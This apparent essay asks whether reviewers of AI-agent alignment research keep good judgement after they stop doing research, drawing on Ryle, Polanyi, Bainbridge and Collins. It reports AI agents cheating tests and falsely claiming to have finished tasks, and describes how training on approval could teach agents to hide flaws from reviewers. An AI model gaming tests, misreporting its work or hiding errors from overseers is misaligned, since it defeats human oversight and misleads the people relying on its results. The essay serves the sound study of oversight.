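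In the same discussion, Leike agreed with part of Wentworth's objection. He thought people would eventually find it very difficult to tell AI-written proposals that are good from those that only look good, and he doubted that unaided reviewers could avoid accepting bad ones. He was less concerned about reviewers wrongly rejecting good proposals, because developers can use more computing power to generate more.

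The damage from training on approval depends on what happens to the flaws. The invented reviewer from earlier receives 100 papers, 30 of them with one serious flaw each, and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Training could teach the agents to avoid every flaw she would have found, making those papers sound, or to write the papers so that she no longer finds the flaws.

| Flawed share of approved papers (invented figures) | Practising, finds 70% before training | Lapsed, finds 40% before training |
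|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 22% |
| Training removes the flaws she would find | 9 ÷ 90.9 ≈ 10% | 18 ÷ 91.8 ≈ 20% |
| Training hides them | 30 ÷ 93 ≈ 32% | 30 ÷ 93 ≈ 32% |

After either kind of training, the reviewer finds no real flaws, and the seven to nine papers she rejects are all sound. She can't tell from her verdicts whether the training made the agents better researchers or better at getting past her.

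### Hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge "hard to supervise", and name three in alignment research: judging what indirect evidence implies, combining many results into an overall safety assessment, and deciding which lines of research deserve resources.

People who make this case draw partly on the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because experiments could contradict it. Researchers correct mistakes less well in fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake by seeing how a dangerous model behaves after its release.

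Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce bad work that looks good. But Bowkis and colleagues admit that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so their claim that errors will become harder to catch is a prediction. They doubt that choosing and training reviewers more carefully would be enough, because they think human judgement is too limited.

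### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can go wrong even if every paper in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer begins by thinking that the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each paper reports one test. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. A model that has passed them all is then unsafe with probability

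(1/1024) ÷ (1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose the tests work only if the shared theory is right, which has a probability of 80%, and that an unsafe model passes every test if the theory is wrong. An unsafe model then passes all ten with probability 0.8 × (1/1024) + 0.2 ≈ 0.201, and a model that has passed is unsafe with probability

0.201 ÷ (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%.

A hundred papers based on the same theory would still leave the risk at about 17%. A reviewer who was 99% sure of the theory would put it at about 1%. A reviewer's conclusion depends almost entirely on her confidence in the theory, which none of the papers tests.

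Real cases would be messier. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. Papers in a group can depend on one another even if every pair is independent. A reviewer could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick a few key papers, but then she would have to trust the agent's choice.

### What lost practice would add

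Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-made research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. They discuss human judgement in general and don't compare reviewers who still do research with those who have stopped. Losing practice would make some of the five problems worse and hardly affect others.

The first is optimisation pressure, meaning that training on approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers overlook. Lapsed reviewers overlook more, so if their verdicts train the agents, more kinds of error survive. In the invented figures above, after training that removes flaws, the flawed share is 20% with a lapsed reviewer and 10% with a practising one. Earlier gains could also disappear, because training stops penalising an error once reviewers stop noticing it.

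Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file after the misbehaviour the test looks for, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Experience with human research doesn't prepare reviewers for such mistakes, so those who have stopped doing research may be almost as good at catching them as those who still do it. Reviewers who debug experiments run by agents are an exception, because they see these mistakes regularly and would lose that familiarity if they stopped.

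Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors. If agents also invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure affects every study that optimises for it. Researchers who have used a method know where it fails, which helps them see which papers would fail for the same reason. A reviewer who has stopped doing research has older knowledge of methods and may learn about newer ones mainly from what agents write. She could then adopt the agents' mistaken assumptions, and her review would no longer be an independent check on their work.

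Agents also produce research in large volumes, which makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Reviewers who stop doing research have more time to review, but they take longer on each paper. The invented reviewer needed 10 hours per paper while she was doing research and 20 after she stopped. If she used to spend half of a 2,000-hour working year on research, she reviewed 100 papers in the other 1,000 hours. Now she spends all 2,000 hours reviewing and still gets through 100. In this example, the extra time makes up for her slower reading but not for the flaws she no longer finds.

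Continuing to do research doesn't help reviewers with the last of the five problems, arguments that nobody can follow. But agents will probably first produce arguments that reviewers who still do research can follow with effort and those who have stopped can't. Reviewers who have stopped would therefore lose the ability to check the work sooner than the others, when agents were less capable.

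## The case that judging research depends on doing it

According to an argument older than Wentworth's, people judge a piece of work with the same know-how they would use to do it, so a reviewer who stops doing research loses part of her ability to review. Wentworth's argument is instead about how hard the research itself is to check.

### Ryle on critics and performers

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things. A boy either knows that Sussex is an English county or doesn't, but he can play chess badly, fairly well or superbly. A pupil can be told a fact in a moment but learns a skill gradually.

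Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought that understanding other people's performances is a skill, and that it requires some competence in performances of the same kind. Someone who can't play chess can see the moves as clearly as a player can, but can't tell the clever ones from the stupid ones. A critic of prose style, experimental technique or embroidery, Ryle writes, "must at least know how to write, experiment or sew".

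His reason is that doing and judging are different uses of one ability. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge to tie one, to correct a friend's attempt, and to work out from a botched knot what went wrong. Reviewers reason in the same way when they trace a strange result to the mistake that produced it.

Ryle adds that the critic needs less skill than the performer. "It does not take genius to recognise genius", he writes, and a good drama critic may be a poor actor. An ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's tactics and, after much study, may understand particular games completely, though never as quickly or surely as the champion. This should encourage people who plan to automate research, because it implies that reviewers needn't match the skill of the agents whose work they judge.

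Ryle doesn't say how much skill is enough, and he argues from examples without measuring anything. His argument counts most against reviewers who have never done research. Someone who stopped sewing ten years ago still knows how to sew, though perhaps less well, and may still have all the competence Ryle asks of a critic.

### Polanyi on what experts can't explain

Ryle also mentions a sailor boy who can see whether someone has tied a knot properly but probably couldn't describe how to tie it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, built a theory on cases like this, starting from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to say how. This know-how, which people gain by doing and can't fully put into words, is called tacit knowledge.

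Polanyi argues that recognising something is also a skill of this sort. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to list the features they go by. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Taxonomists need many years of practice before they can classify new insects expertly. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi put connoisseurship, the trained ability to judge quality, in the chapter on skills.

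Polanyi thinks experts rely on many small clues while attending to the whole, and lose the whole if they focus on the clues, as a batsman misses the ball if he looks at his bat. This is a reason to doubt that a checklist could replace a reviewer's judgement. But Polanyi also says that taking a thing apart deepens our understanding of it if we then put it back together, so a checklist could help a reviewer who already has a sense of the whole.

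*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) describes simple experiments published in 1947 by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find a fault in the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. He thinks they missed nothing by ignoring it. A reviewer who went by a checklist would have had to approve the paper. This is a single anecdote that happened to turn out well, and Polanyi admits that the same kind of opinion sometimes suppresses original work.

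The other examples support the argument less than they seem to. Doctors learn to diagnose diseases and taxonomists learn to classify insects by practising those judgements under a teacher. These examples show that people need practice to judge well, but not that they need to practise producing what they judge. A reviewer who reads research reports all day may also be getting practice in judging.

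Recruits who have never done research are worse off on Polanyi's account. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which he explains that apprentices who watch a master pick up the rules of the art, including rules the master doesn't know he follows. If the masters stop doing research, apprentices can still watch them review but can't watch them run experiments.

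### Kruger and Dunning on noticing one's own mistakes

Someone who judges badly may not know it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on humour, logic and grammar. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked around the 12th percentile on average but put themselves around the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning's explanation is close to Ryle's argument. People need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one, so those who lack it make mistakes and fail to see them. In a follow-up, the best and worst scorers on the grammar test marked other people's answers. The worst scorers marked less accurately than the best, and seeing better work didn't make them think less of their own.

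The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller disputed the finding about self-assessment in 2002, arguing that it is mostly a statistical effect. The bottom quarter's true average is the 12.5th percentile and the top quarter's is the 87.5th. If everyone guessed they were at the 60th, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by an average of 47.5 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by 27.5. Real guesses are only loosely related to ability, and most people think they are above average, so much of the gap would appear even if weak performers were no worse than others at seeing their own faults.

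That criticism doesn't apply to the marking experiment, which compared people's marks with the correct answers. But marking a grammar test without an answer key is almost the same task as taking it, so we should expect people who are good at one to be good at the other. Reviewing a study is much less like running one. Kruger and Dunning also compared strong performers with weak ones, so their results are weak evidence about someone who was once strong and has stopped practising.

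### Bainbridge on the operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to people whose job changes from doing to watching. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when the plant is misbehaving, which calls for more skill than usual.

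The same happens to knowledge. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge says operators develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Operators taught it in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Today's alignment researchers resemble those former manual operators. If they review agents' work well, that will be weak evidence that recruits who never ran an experiment can too.

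Bainbridge also describes a task she calls impossible. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. He can't check them in detail while the computer is running, so he can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Reviewers would be in a similar position once agents did better research than they could.

Some of the problems Bainbridge describes depend on speed, and those don't carry over to research. An operator may have seconds to respond but need up to half an hour to work out what the plant is doing, while a reviewer can spend a week on a paper. Bainbridge concludes that people who aren't under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But her point that knowledge develops through use and feedback applies at any speed, and it is the stronger reason to worry about reviewers.

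### The paradox of supervision

Some of Anthropic's staff have similar worries. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude effectively requires supervising it, which requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much.

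Debugging shows how this could happen. One employee explained that people who track down a hard bug themselves read documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but that teach them how the whole system works. Claude takes them straight to the problem, so they learn less. In the survey, 55% of respondents used Claude for debugging every day. Another person used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI, and so has to look up things they could once recall instantly.

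A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior engineer might suggest, and said it took experience to see the danger. One person worried about losing skills mainly because it would make them worse at using AI safely. Some people deliberately do tasks without Claude to stay sharp.

Others were less concerned. One engineer said they still had to think problems through when using AI, and that it had sped up their learning. Another was "for sure atrophying" but thought the skills could come back if needed. A third had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Another objected to the word "rusty" because it implies that coding will go back to what it was before AI. The objection may be right about writing code, but people could still need the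 skill to review it.

These are opinions, and nobody tested whether the staff had become worse at finding errors. About half the respondents answered a general invitation, and the rest were the 31% who replied to direct messages, so people with strong views were probably over-represented. Their answers weren't anonymous, and their employer makes Claude. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so most were still practising when they answered. The survey came before Claude took over almost all of the company's research coding.

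In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies in which people who used AI became less vigilant and thought less critically. In one, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Like Wentworth, they worry about training on approval. They add that tired overseers approve too quickly, which could lead agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

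Overseers get tired and fall into the habit of approving, which a break or a better interface can help with. They may also lose the skill to judge the work, which rest won't restore. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns attention and over-reliance, which would also affect reviewers who still do research.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. But a reviewer who reads a finished study is closer to the person with the search engine. The second objection is that better tools will help. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, and that following them takes abilities that AI use wears down. The third is that oversight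 will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems. In alignment research this objection is also circular, because somebody has to judge whether the alignment worked.

An organisation might let its reviewers' skills decline even if it sees the problem coming. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and chooses how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the fewer errors extra human skill prevents while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical illustration, a better checker raises the detection rate from 86.8% to 99.3%, and the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, its reviewers catch 21.5% of errors, compared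 with 75.0% in an organisation with a less informative checker. These figures depend on assumptions Gan and Gan chose, including that people know when the checker has failed. The AI critics that Leike hopes will find flaws could fail silently by overlooking the same errors as the agents.

### Five checks on one report

An invented example shows where a reviewer needs hands-on experience. An AI agent trains a model on 2,000 examples of honest answers, then tests the trained and untrained versions on the same 500 questions, each of which gives the model some reason to lie about its work. The untrained model lies in 100 answers (20%) and the trained model in 60 (12%). The agent writes a clear report concluding that its method cuts deception by 40%. A reviewer makes five checks, any one of which could overturn the conclusion.

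She starts with data leakage. If test questions also appear in the training examples, the model may do well from memory. Any checklist includes this, and a program can search for duplicates. Suppose the program finds none, but the agent wrote both sets from the same story templates and changed the details. On the 300 questions that share a template with the training examples, lies fell from 60 to 20. On the other 200 they stayed at 40, so the whole improvement came from situations the model had practised. A reviewer who follows the checklist will be satisfied that there are no duplicates, but one who once had to withdraw a result because she built a test set this way will ask how the agent wrote the questions.

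The agent compared its method with no training, which is a weak baseline because further training of almost any kind can change a model's behaviour. A fairer comparison is the same amount of training on ordinary text. If that brings the number of lies down to 70, the honest examples account for only 10 of the 40 lies that disappeared. To ask for this comparison, the reviewer has to know what else could have caused the effect, and she can get that domain knowledge by reading other people's papers.

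Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. The agent used one seed. Ryle points out that we can't tell from one bull's-eye whether a soldier hit it by skill or luck. Suppose four more runs with different seeds produce lies in 19%, 21%, 15% and 18% of answers. With the original 12%, the average is (12 + 19 + 21 + 15 + 18) ÷ 5 = 17%, so most of the improvement was luck. A checklist is enough to catch this problem, because anyone can apply a rule that requires five seeds.

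Next she asks what the metric misses. The agent counted an answer as deceptive only if it contained a false statement, but a model can also mislead people by changing the subject. If evasive answers rose from 20 to 60 after training, the model has replaced 40 lies with 40 evasions. The reviewer needs domain knowledge to notice this gap, and she has to read transcripts to find out whether it matters. As Polanyi would expect, someone who has read thousands of transcripts may sense that the answers are odd before she can say why. She could keep reading transcripts without running experiments, but Claude already does most of this reading at Anthropic.

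Finally, the agent may not have reported all its runs. Suppose it tried 12 versions of the method and described only the best one. If none of them worked, and each had a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success was 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. A program can count the runs if the logs are complete. Otherwise, the reviewer has to notice small signs, such as training that lasted exactly 1,740 steps for no stated reason, or the absence of a comparison that any researcher would have tried. People who have been tempted to leave out their own disappointing runs are more likely to notice these signs.

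| Check | Caught with a checklist | Caught with domain knowledge | Caught with experience of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Identical questions | | Shared templates |
| Weak baseline | No baseline at all | An unfair baseline | |
| Seeds | Too few runs | | |
| What the metric misses | | Deception without false statements | Odd answers in transcripts |
| The unreported run | Extra runs in complete logs | | Signs of selection when logs are missing |

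Experience determines whether a reviewer catches the shared templates, and whether they catch the unreported run when the logs are missing. Even in these cases, a laboratory could make up for a lack of experience by requiring agents to submit complete logs and adding a line about templates to its checklist. Once somebody has described a mistake, other reviewers can look for it without having made it themselves.

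Reviewers who no longer do research can't read about mistakes that nobody has described yet, and new research methods bring new mistakes. Somebody has to discover these, usually by working out why an experiment went wrong. This is a good argument for keeping some practising researchers among the reviewers, but a weaker one for requiring every reviewer to be one.

### Needing a skill once and needing to keep using it

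The position holds both that reviewers must have done research and that they must keep doing it. Ryle and Polanyi mainly support the first claim. So does the account of a senior engineer in Anthropic's study, who mostly uses AI where they already know what the answer should look like. They learned this by doing software engineering "the hard way", and would worry more about their skills if they were earlier in their career.

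The second claim is often put too strongly. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, defines the test of oversight as whether the overseer could still do the job without AI. That test is too strict by Ryle's standard, since a critic can be a poor performer. The article's example of a lawyer is more persuasive. After two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, she may lose her feel for what is missing from a contract. But the article gives no evidence about whether or when this happens.

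Bainbridge gives a better reason for continued practice, which is that it provides feedback. Reviewers use their knowledge whenever they review, but they seldom find out whether they were right. If a researcher makes a mistake in her own experiment, the code may crash or a second run may contradict the first, whereas a reviewer who approves a flawed study may never hear about it. If feedback is what matters, reviewers could stop doing research and keep their judgement as long as someone told them which errors they had missed, but without that feedback they would get worse however many papers they read.

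In Gan and Gan's framework, reviewers can replace lost skill through simulations or designed exercises as well as through routine work, but whether a particular exercise works has to be assessed task by task.

Their framework also addresses the engineer's view that lost skills could come back when needed. Retraining takes time, and reviewers must keep making decisions while it happens. Suppose they lose 10% of their skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay at the required level until then, they must start with 1.372 times as much skill as they need, because 1.372 × 0.9³ = 1. If a laboratory waits to retrain its reviewers until they have missed something important, the retraining will come too late for the models they have already approved. The 10% is an assumption, though, and if research judgement fades much more slowly, a researcher could give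 up experiments and still review well for years.

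## The case that good judgement outlasts hands-on work

A researcher who has given up experiments still goes to meetings, argues with colleagues and hears about other people's failures. Harry Collins and Robert Evans think this kind of talk can keep her judgement good, and can even give good judgement to someone who has never done the work. They disagree with Ryle, who held that a critic of experimental technique must know how to experiment.

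### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, separate two abilities that most people acquire together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as building its instruments or making its calculations. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language practitioners use to discuss that work with one another. Collins and Evans argue that a person can come to understand the work through conversation well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, although nobody can learn to do the work that way.

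Collins and Evans think newcomers need years among specialists to gain this fluency, because conversation depends on tacit knowledge that papers and textbooks don't teach. Goddiksen suggested that classroom teaching could provide some of the fluency. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte replied, in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, that this proposal leaves out the tacit part. On their view, a recruit who has taken courses in alignment but never spent time among researchers has neither contributory nor interactional expertise.

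The boldest version of the idea, the "strong interactional hypothesis", holds that someone who has only talked to practitioners could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test using language alone. Collins and Evans doubted this and set out to find where it fails. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) describes a test in which people blind since early childhood pretended to be sighted. A sighted judge asked how accurately a person can tell whether a tennis ball touched the line or landed a millimetre or two out. The blind participant answered that players are seldom standing in line with the ball, and that even a line judge couldn't see a gap of one millimetre. The hypothesis survived, which surprised Collins and Evans. But blind people have listened to sighted people all their lives, whereas a reviewer may get a few hours a week with practising researchers.

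The theory of interactional expertise is encouraging for reviewers who stop doing research. Anyone who has done research in a field also speaks its language, so these reviewers already have interactional expertise and only need to maintain it.

### Seven questions about gravitational waves

Collins, a sociologist, tested the idea on himself. In 1972 he first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists, who look for faint ripples in space by using lasers to measure tiny changes in the length of long arms. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists, but he couldn't do their calculations, help build their apparatus or contribute to their papers.

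Collins showed his technical judgement in a 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO. Barish told him that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already brought noise down to the level LIGO needed, and that arms of 4 kilometres, a hundred times longer, would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that the large detectors would need to get enough light. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the arrangement could bring new noise. He considered this a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

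A reviewer of alignment research has to ask this kind of question whenever someone uses a small experiment as evidence about a larger system. But Collins was drawing on the arguments of Bob Spero, a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, and he did not claim the right to overrule Barish. He wrote that the decision belonged to the scientists who had to act on it and answer for it. Unlike Collins, a reviewer who approves a safety assessment has to answer for it.

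*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) recounts the formal test, which *Nature* reported in 2006. One gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and a second answered them by email, as did Collins. Nine others then read both sets of answers, with the names hidden, and tried to pick out Collins. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two took him for the physicist.

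Two judges guessing at random would both have made that mistake a quarter of the time, so the result depends on the seven who couldn't decide. All nine read the same answers, so if the questions were too easy, every judge had the same weak evidence.

The rules, as Collins and Evans list them, also excluded much of what physicists know. They barred mathematics and personal questions, such as who supervised your doctorate, and required editing to remove obvious signs of style. Collins answered questions that somebody else had thought of, whereas a reviewer has to come up with the questions, usually while reading a report whose author believes it is sound.

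### The retest in 2015

By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year, and he suspected that his expertise had faded. He took a second test, this time with eight questions, and also gave it to three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several people marked the answers without knowing who had written them, giving each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

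| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by 2 physicists from other fields | Marked by 2 social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 18 | 20 |

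When specialists marked the answers, Collins scored almost as well as the specialists did. His own marking matters more here, because it is closer to reviewing than answering is. He put the gravitational-wave physicists 10 points ahead of the astronomers, and the specialists put them 8 points ahead. Social scientists who were new to the subject put them only 2 points ahead. Of the two physicists from other fields, one clearly picked out the specialists, while the other's marks were close to random. The test was small, but Collins, who had only talked about the field, judged answers better than at least one working physicist from outside it.

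Collins also marked the specialists lower than their colleagues did, and he looked into why. One question asked what a detector gains from being underground, and he thought all the physicists had answered it wrongly. He expected them to say that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, which had been the correct answer about a decade earlier. Since then, physicists had found that this effect is small and that ripples in the ground matter more. He did not notice his mistake when reading the answers and discovered it only by asking around.

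He thinks he could have repaired such gaps in a short conversation, but his lost familiarity with the physicists would take years to rebuild. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, Collins counted 45 people writing in the emails he had saved, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. When he told one physicist that an argument seemed very weird, the physicist agreed but added that it was less weird considering who had made it. Collins couldn't make that allowance because he didn't know the person. He calls this ability to judge fellow experts "domain-specific discrimination".

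Collins's standard example is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed that gravitational waves he had reported earlier matched bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about the paper, he found that only he had read it, because Weber had lost so much credibility that the others ignored it. To outsiders, the paper looks like it could win a Nobel Prize. In 2015 it still passed the automatic screening for submissions to an online archive of physics papers.

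### Objections to the idea

*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, objects to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by saying that many physicists don't need mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to his work. The objection also applies to alignment research, because a reviewer there has to calculate how often one of 12 worthless methods will look successful by luck, and can't learn this from years of conversation.

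The same reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who can pass the test, because the physicist knows the basic science and has practice in handling data and instruments. The marks from 2015 are slight evidence against this view, though those questions also required no calculations. Studies of peer reviewers and other observers can test on a larger scale whether people who do the work judge it better.

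Rodrigo Ribeiro and Lima argue that all deep understanding comes from practice. They see no example of anyone who gained interactional expertise from talk alone, since even Collins visited the detectors and watched people at work. Collins and Evans reply that seeing the work helps people learn its language faster but isn't necessary, and that visitors to a detector see mostly concrete covers and steel tubes. Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, once changed his mind about the source of noise in a Japanese detector without testing anything himself. Collins convinced him that it wasn't stray light by telling him that people could shake the beam tube without affecting the output.

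This disagreement matters most for reviewers who have never done research. Those who used to do research have already had all the practice that Ribeiro and Lima could require, unless they think reviewers have to keep practising.

In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix object that the category is too generous, because Collins puts activists, sociologists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. Collins and Evans have a similar worry about people who only believe they understand a field, such as parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism. They observe that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand something when they don't. In his account of the argument with Barish, Collins stops just before his question about power recycling and challenges readers to work out what he should ask next. Reviewers of a well-written report by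 an AI agent could test themselves the same way. If they can't think of a question that the report leaves open, they may understand it less well than they feel they do.

### Judging other people's work in ordinary science

Science already depends on people who judge work they don't do. Many laboratory heads gave up experiments long ago, and funders choose among projects that they couldn't carry out. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that interactional expertise makes this possible. Managers of large projects choose between technologies without contributing to the day-to-day work, and the scientists under them have to respect those choices. Peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact techniques they assess. Committees, including high-level ones that Collins watched at the US National Science Foundation, discuss the results of other people's calculations and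 experiments but do none themselves.

Francis Halzen, for example, is a theoretical physicist who started and directed IceCube, a $270 million project that turned a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice into a detector for particles called neutrinos. He told Collins that he had no special skills for the experimental work. He often visited the Wisconsin laboratory where engineers were building the components, because he needed to talk to them.

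These cases show that people can run science this way, but not how good their judgement is. Like Leike's argument from employment, the argument from these cases relies on organisations surviving. Collins doesn't compare managers who recently did the work with managers who stopped long ago. Halzen and Sanders had also spent years in research of some kind. Collins and Evans call the use of experience from one field in another "referred expertise", and they say it is unclear whether project managers rely on this or on talk. If managers rely on their own past research, reviewers who have stopped doing research could do the job, but those who never did any might not be able to.

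Laboratory heads also have students and junior colleagues who run the experiments and tell them when an instrument breaks or a result disappears on the second attempt. A head who approves a bad idea in March may hear by June that it failed. So she still gets the feedback that Bainbridge thought operators need, without doing the work herself. If agents replace the students, she will get this feedback only if the agents report their failures and she reads the reports.

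Experience can also mislead. Collins and Evans mention the biologist Peter Duesberg and the chemist Kary Mullis, who had won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA. Both denied that HIV causes AIDS, and their views contributed to President Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women in South Africa. Collins and Evans say that the two men's research expertise was out of date, and that such people should sometimes have no say even if they can discuss the field fluently. Mbeki could have listened to the specialists, who disagreed with both men. If every expert on a question had stopped doing research, nobody would be in a position to call the others out of date.

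### Somebody has to be doing the research

Collins and Evans make their claim about individuals. One person can learn from tennis players what tennis is like without holding a racket, but a group can't develop or maintain a language about tennis unless some of its members play. They call interactional expertise "parasitical" for this reason, and expect it to atrophy or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. In 2015 they wrote that this idea still needed testing. Collins's mistake about underground detectors, after about ten years of reduced contact, is some evidence for it.

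An invented example helps compare one reviewer stopping research with everybody stopping. Suppose a field has 20 common kinds of mistake at any time, with flaws spread evenly among them. Each year the four oldest kinds disappear along with the methods that caused them, and four new kinds replace them. A practising reviewer knows all 20 and finds 70% of the flaws of any kind she knows. If she stops doing research and loses touch with the field, she knows only 12 of the 20 kinds after two years, and her detection rate falls to 0.6 × 70% = 42%.

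If she stays in touch, her detection rate depends on the share *p* of new kinds that practising researchers discover, and on the share *h* of those discoveries that she hears about. After five years every kind of mistake is one that appeared after she stopped, and she finds

0.7 × *p* × *h*

of the flaws. If her colleagues discover all the new kinds and she hears about 80% of them, she still finds 56%. If most of her colleagues have stopped too, and the rest discover only 30% of the new kinds, she finds about 17%. She can't make up for this by going to more meetings, because her colleagues don't know about the other mistakes either. The example exaggerates the loss, because some mistakes never go out of date. Researchers were making unfair comparisons long before there were language models, and a lapsed reviewer will still recognise one.

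A laboratory could meet this condition without every reviewer running experiments. A few practising researchers who talk often to everyone else might be enough, though the theory doesn't specify how many. They could work at universities or other companies.

Agents will still be doing research, so a reviewer could talk to them, but this probably wouldn't replace talk among people. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes physicists who decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. They relied mostly on what they had picked up from conversation inside closed groups of experts, which, Collins and Thorne argue, language models can't or don't currently reach. Agents that run a laboratory's experiments would have their own experience to discuss, and they could describe a failed run in far more detail than a tired colleague could. But the reviewer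 would then be learning how to judge the agents from the agents themselves. Collins could question Barish's argument because Spero disagreed with it. Copies of the same model tend to make the same errors, so they are less likely to include one that disagrees, as Spero did.

### Authors whose mistakes are familiar

The position also assumes that authors make the kinds of mistakes reviewers recognise. When physicists talk about one another's work, they pass on which measurements are delicate and which colleagues exaggerate. That knowledge helps them judge only authors who resemble those colleagues. AI agents make some mistakes that no human colleague would make, and a reviewer's sense of who is careful doesn't extend to them.

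She can get to know a model's habits too. In one respect this is easier than getting to know 45 physicists, because thousands of copies of a model behave similarly. But developers replace their models often, and Anthropic's two alignment experiments of 2026 used different ones. Collins says it takes years to learn the competence and biases of a community. A new model may also make different mistakes from the ones she had learned to expect.

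People learn how agents fail largely by debugging failed runs. A researcher who does this can warn her colleagues, who become better reviewers without doing the debugging themselves. If nobody does it, reviewers' knowledge of typical mistakes will date from the years when people wrote the papers, while people will have written less and less of the work under review.

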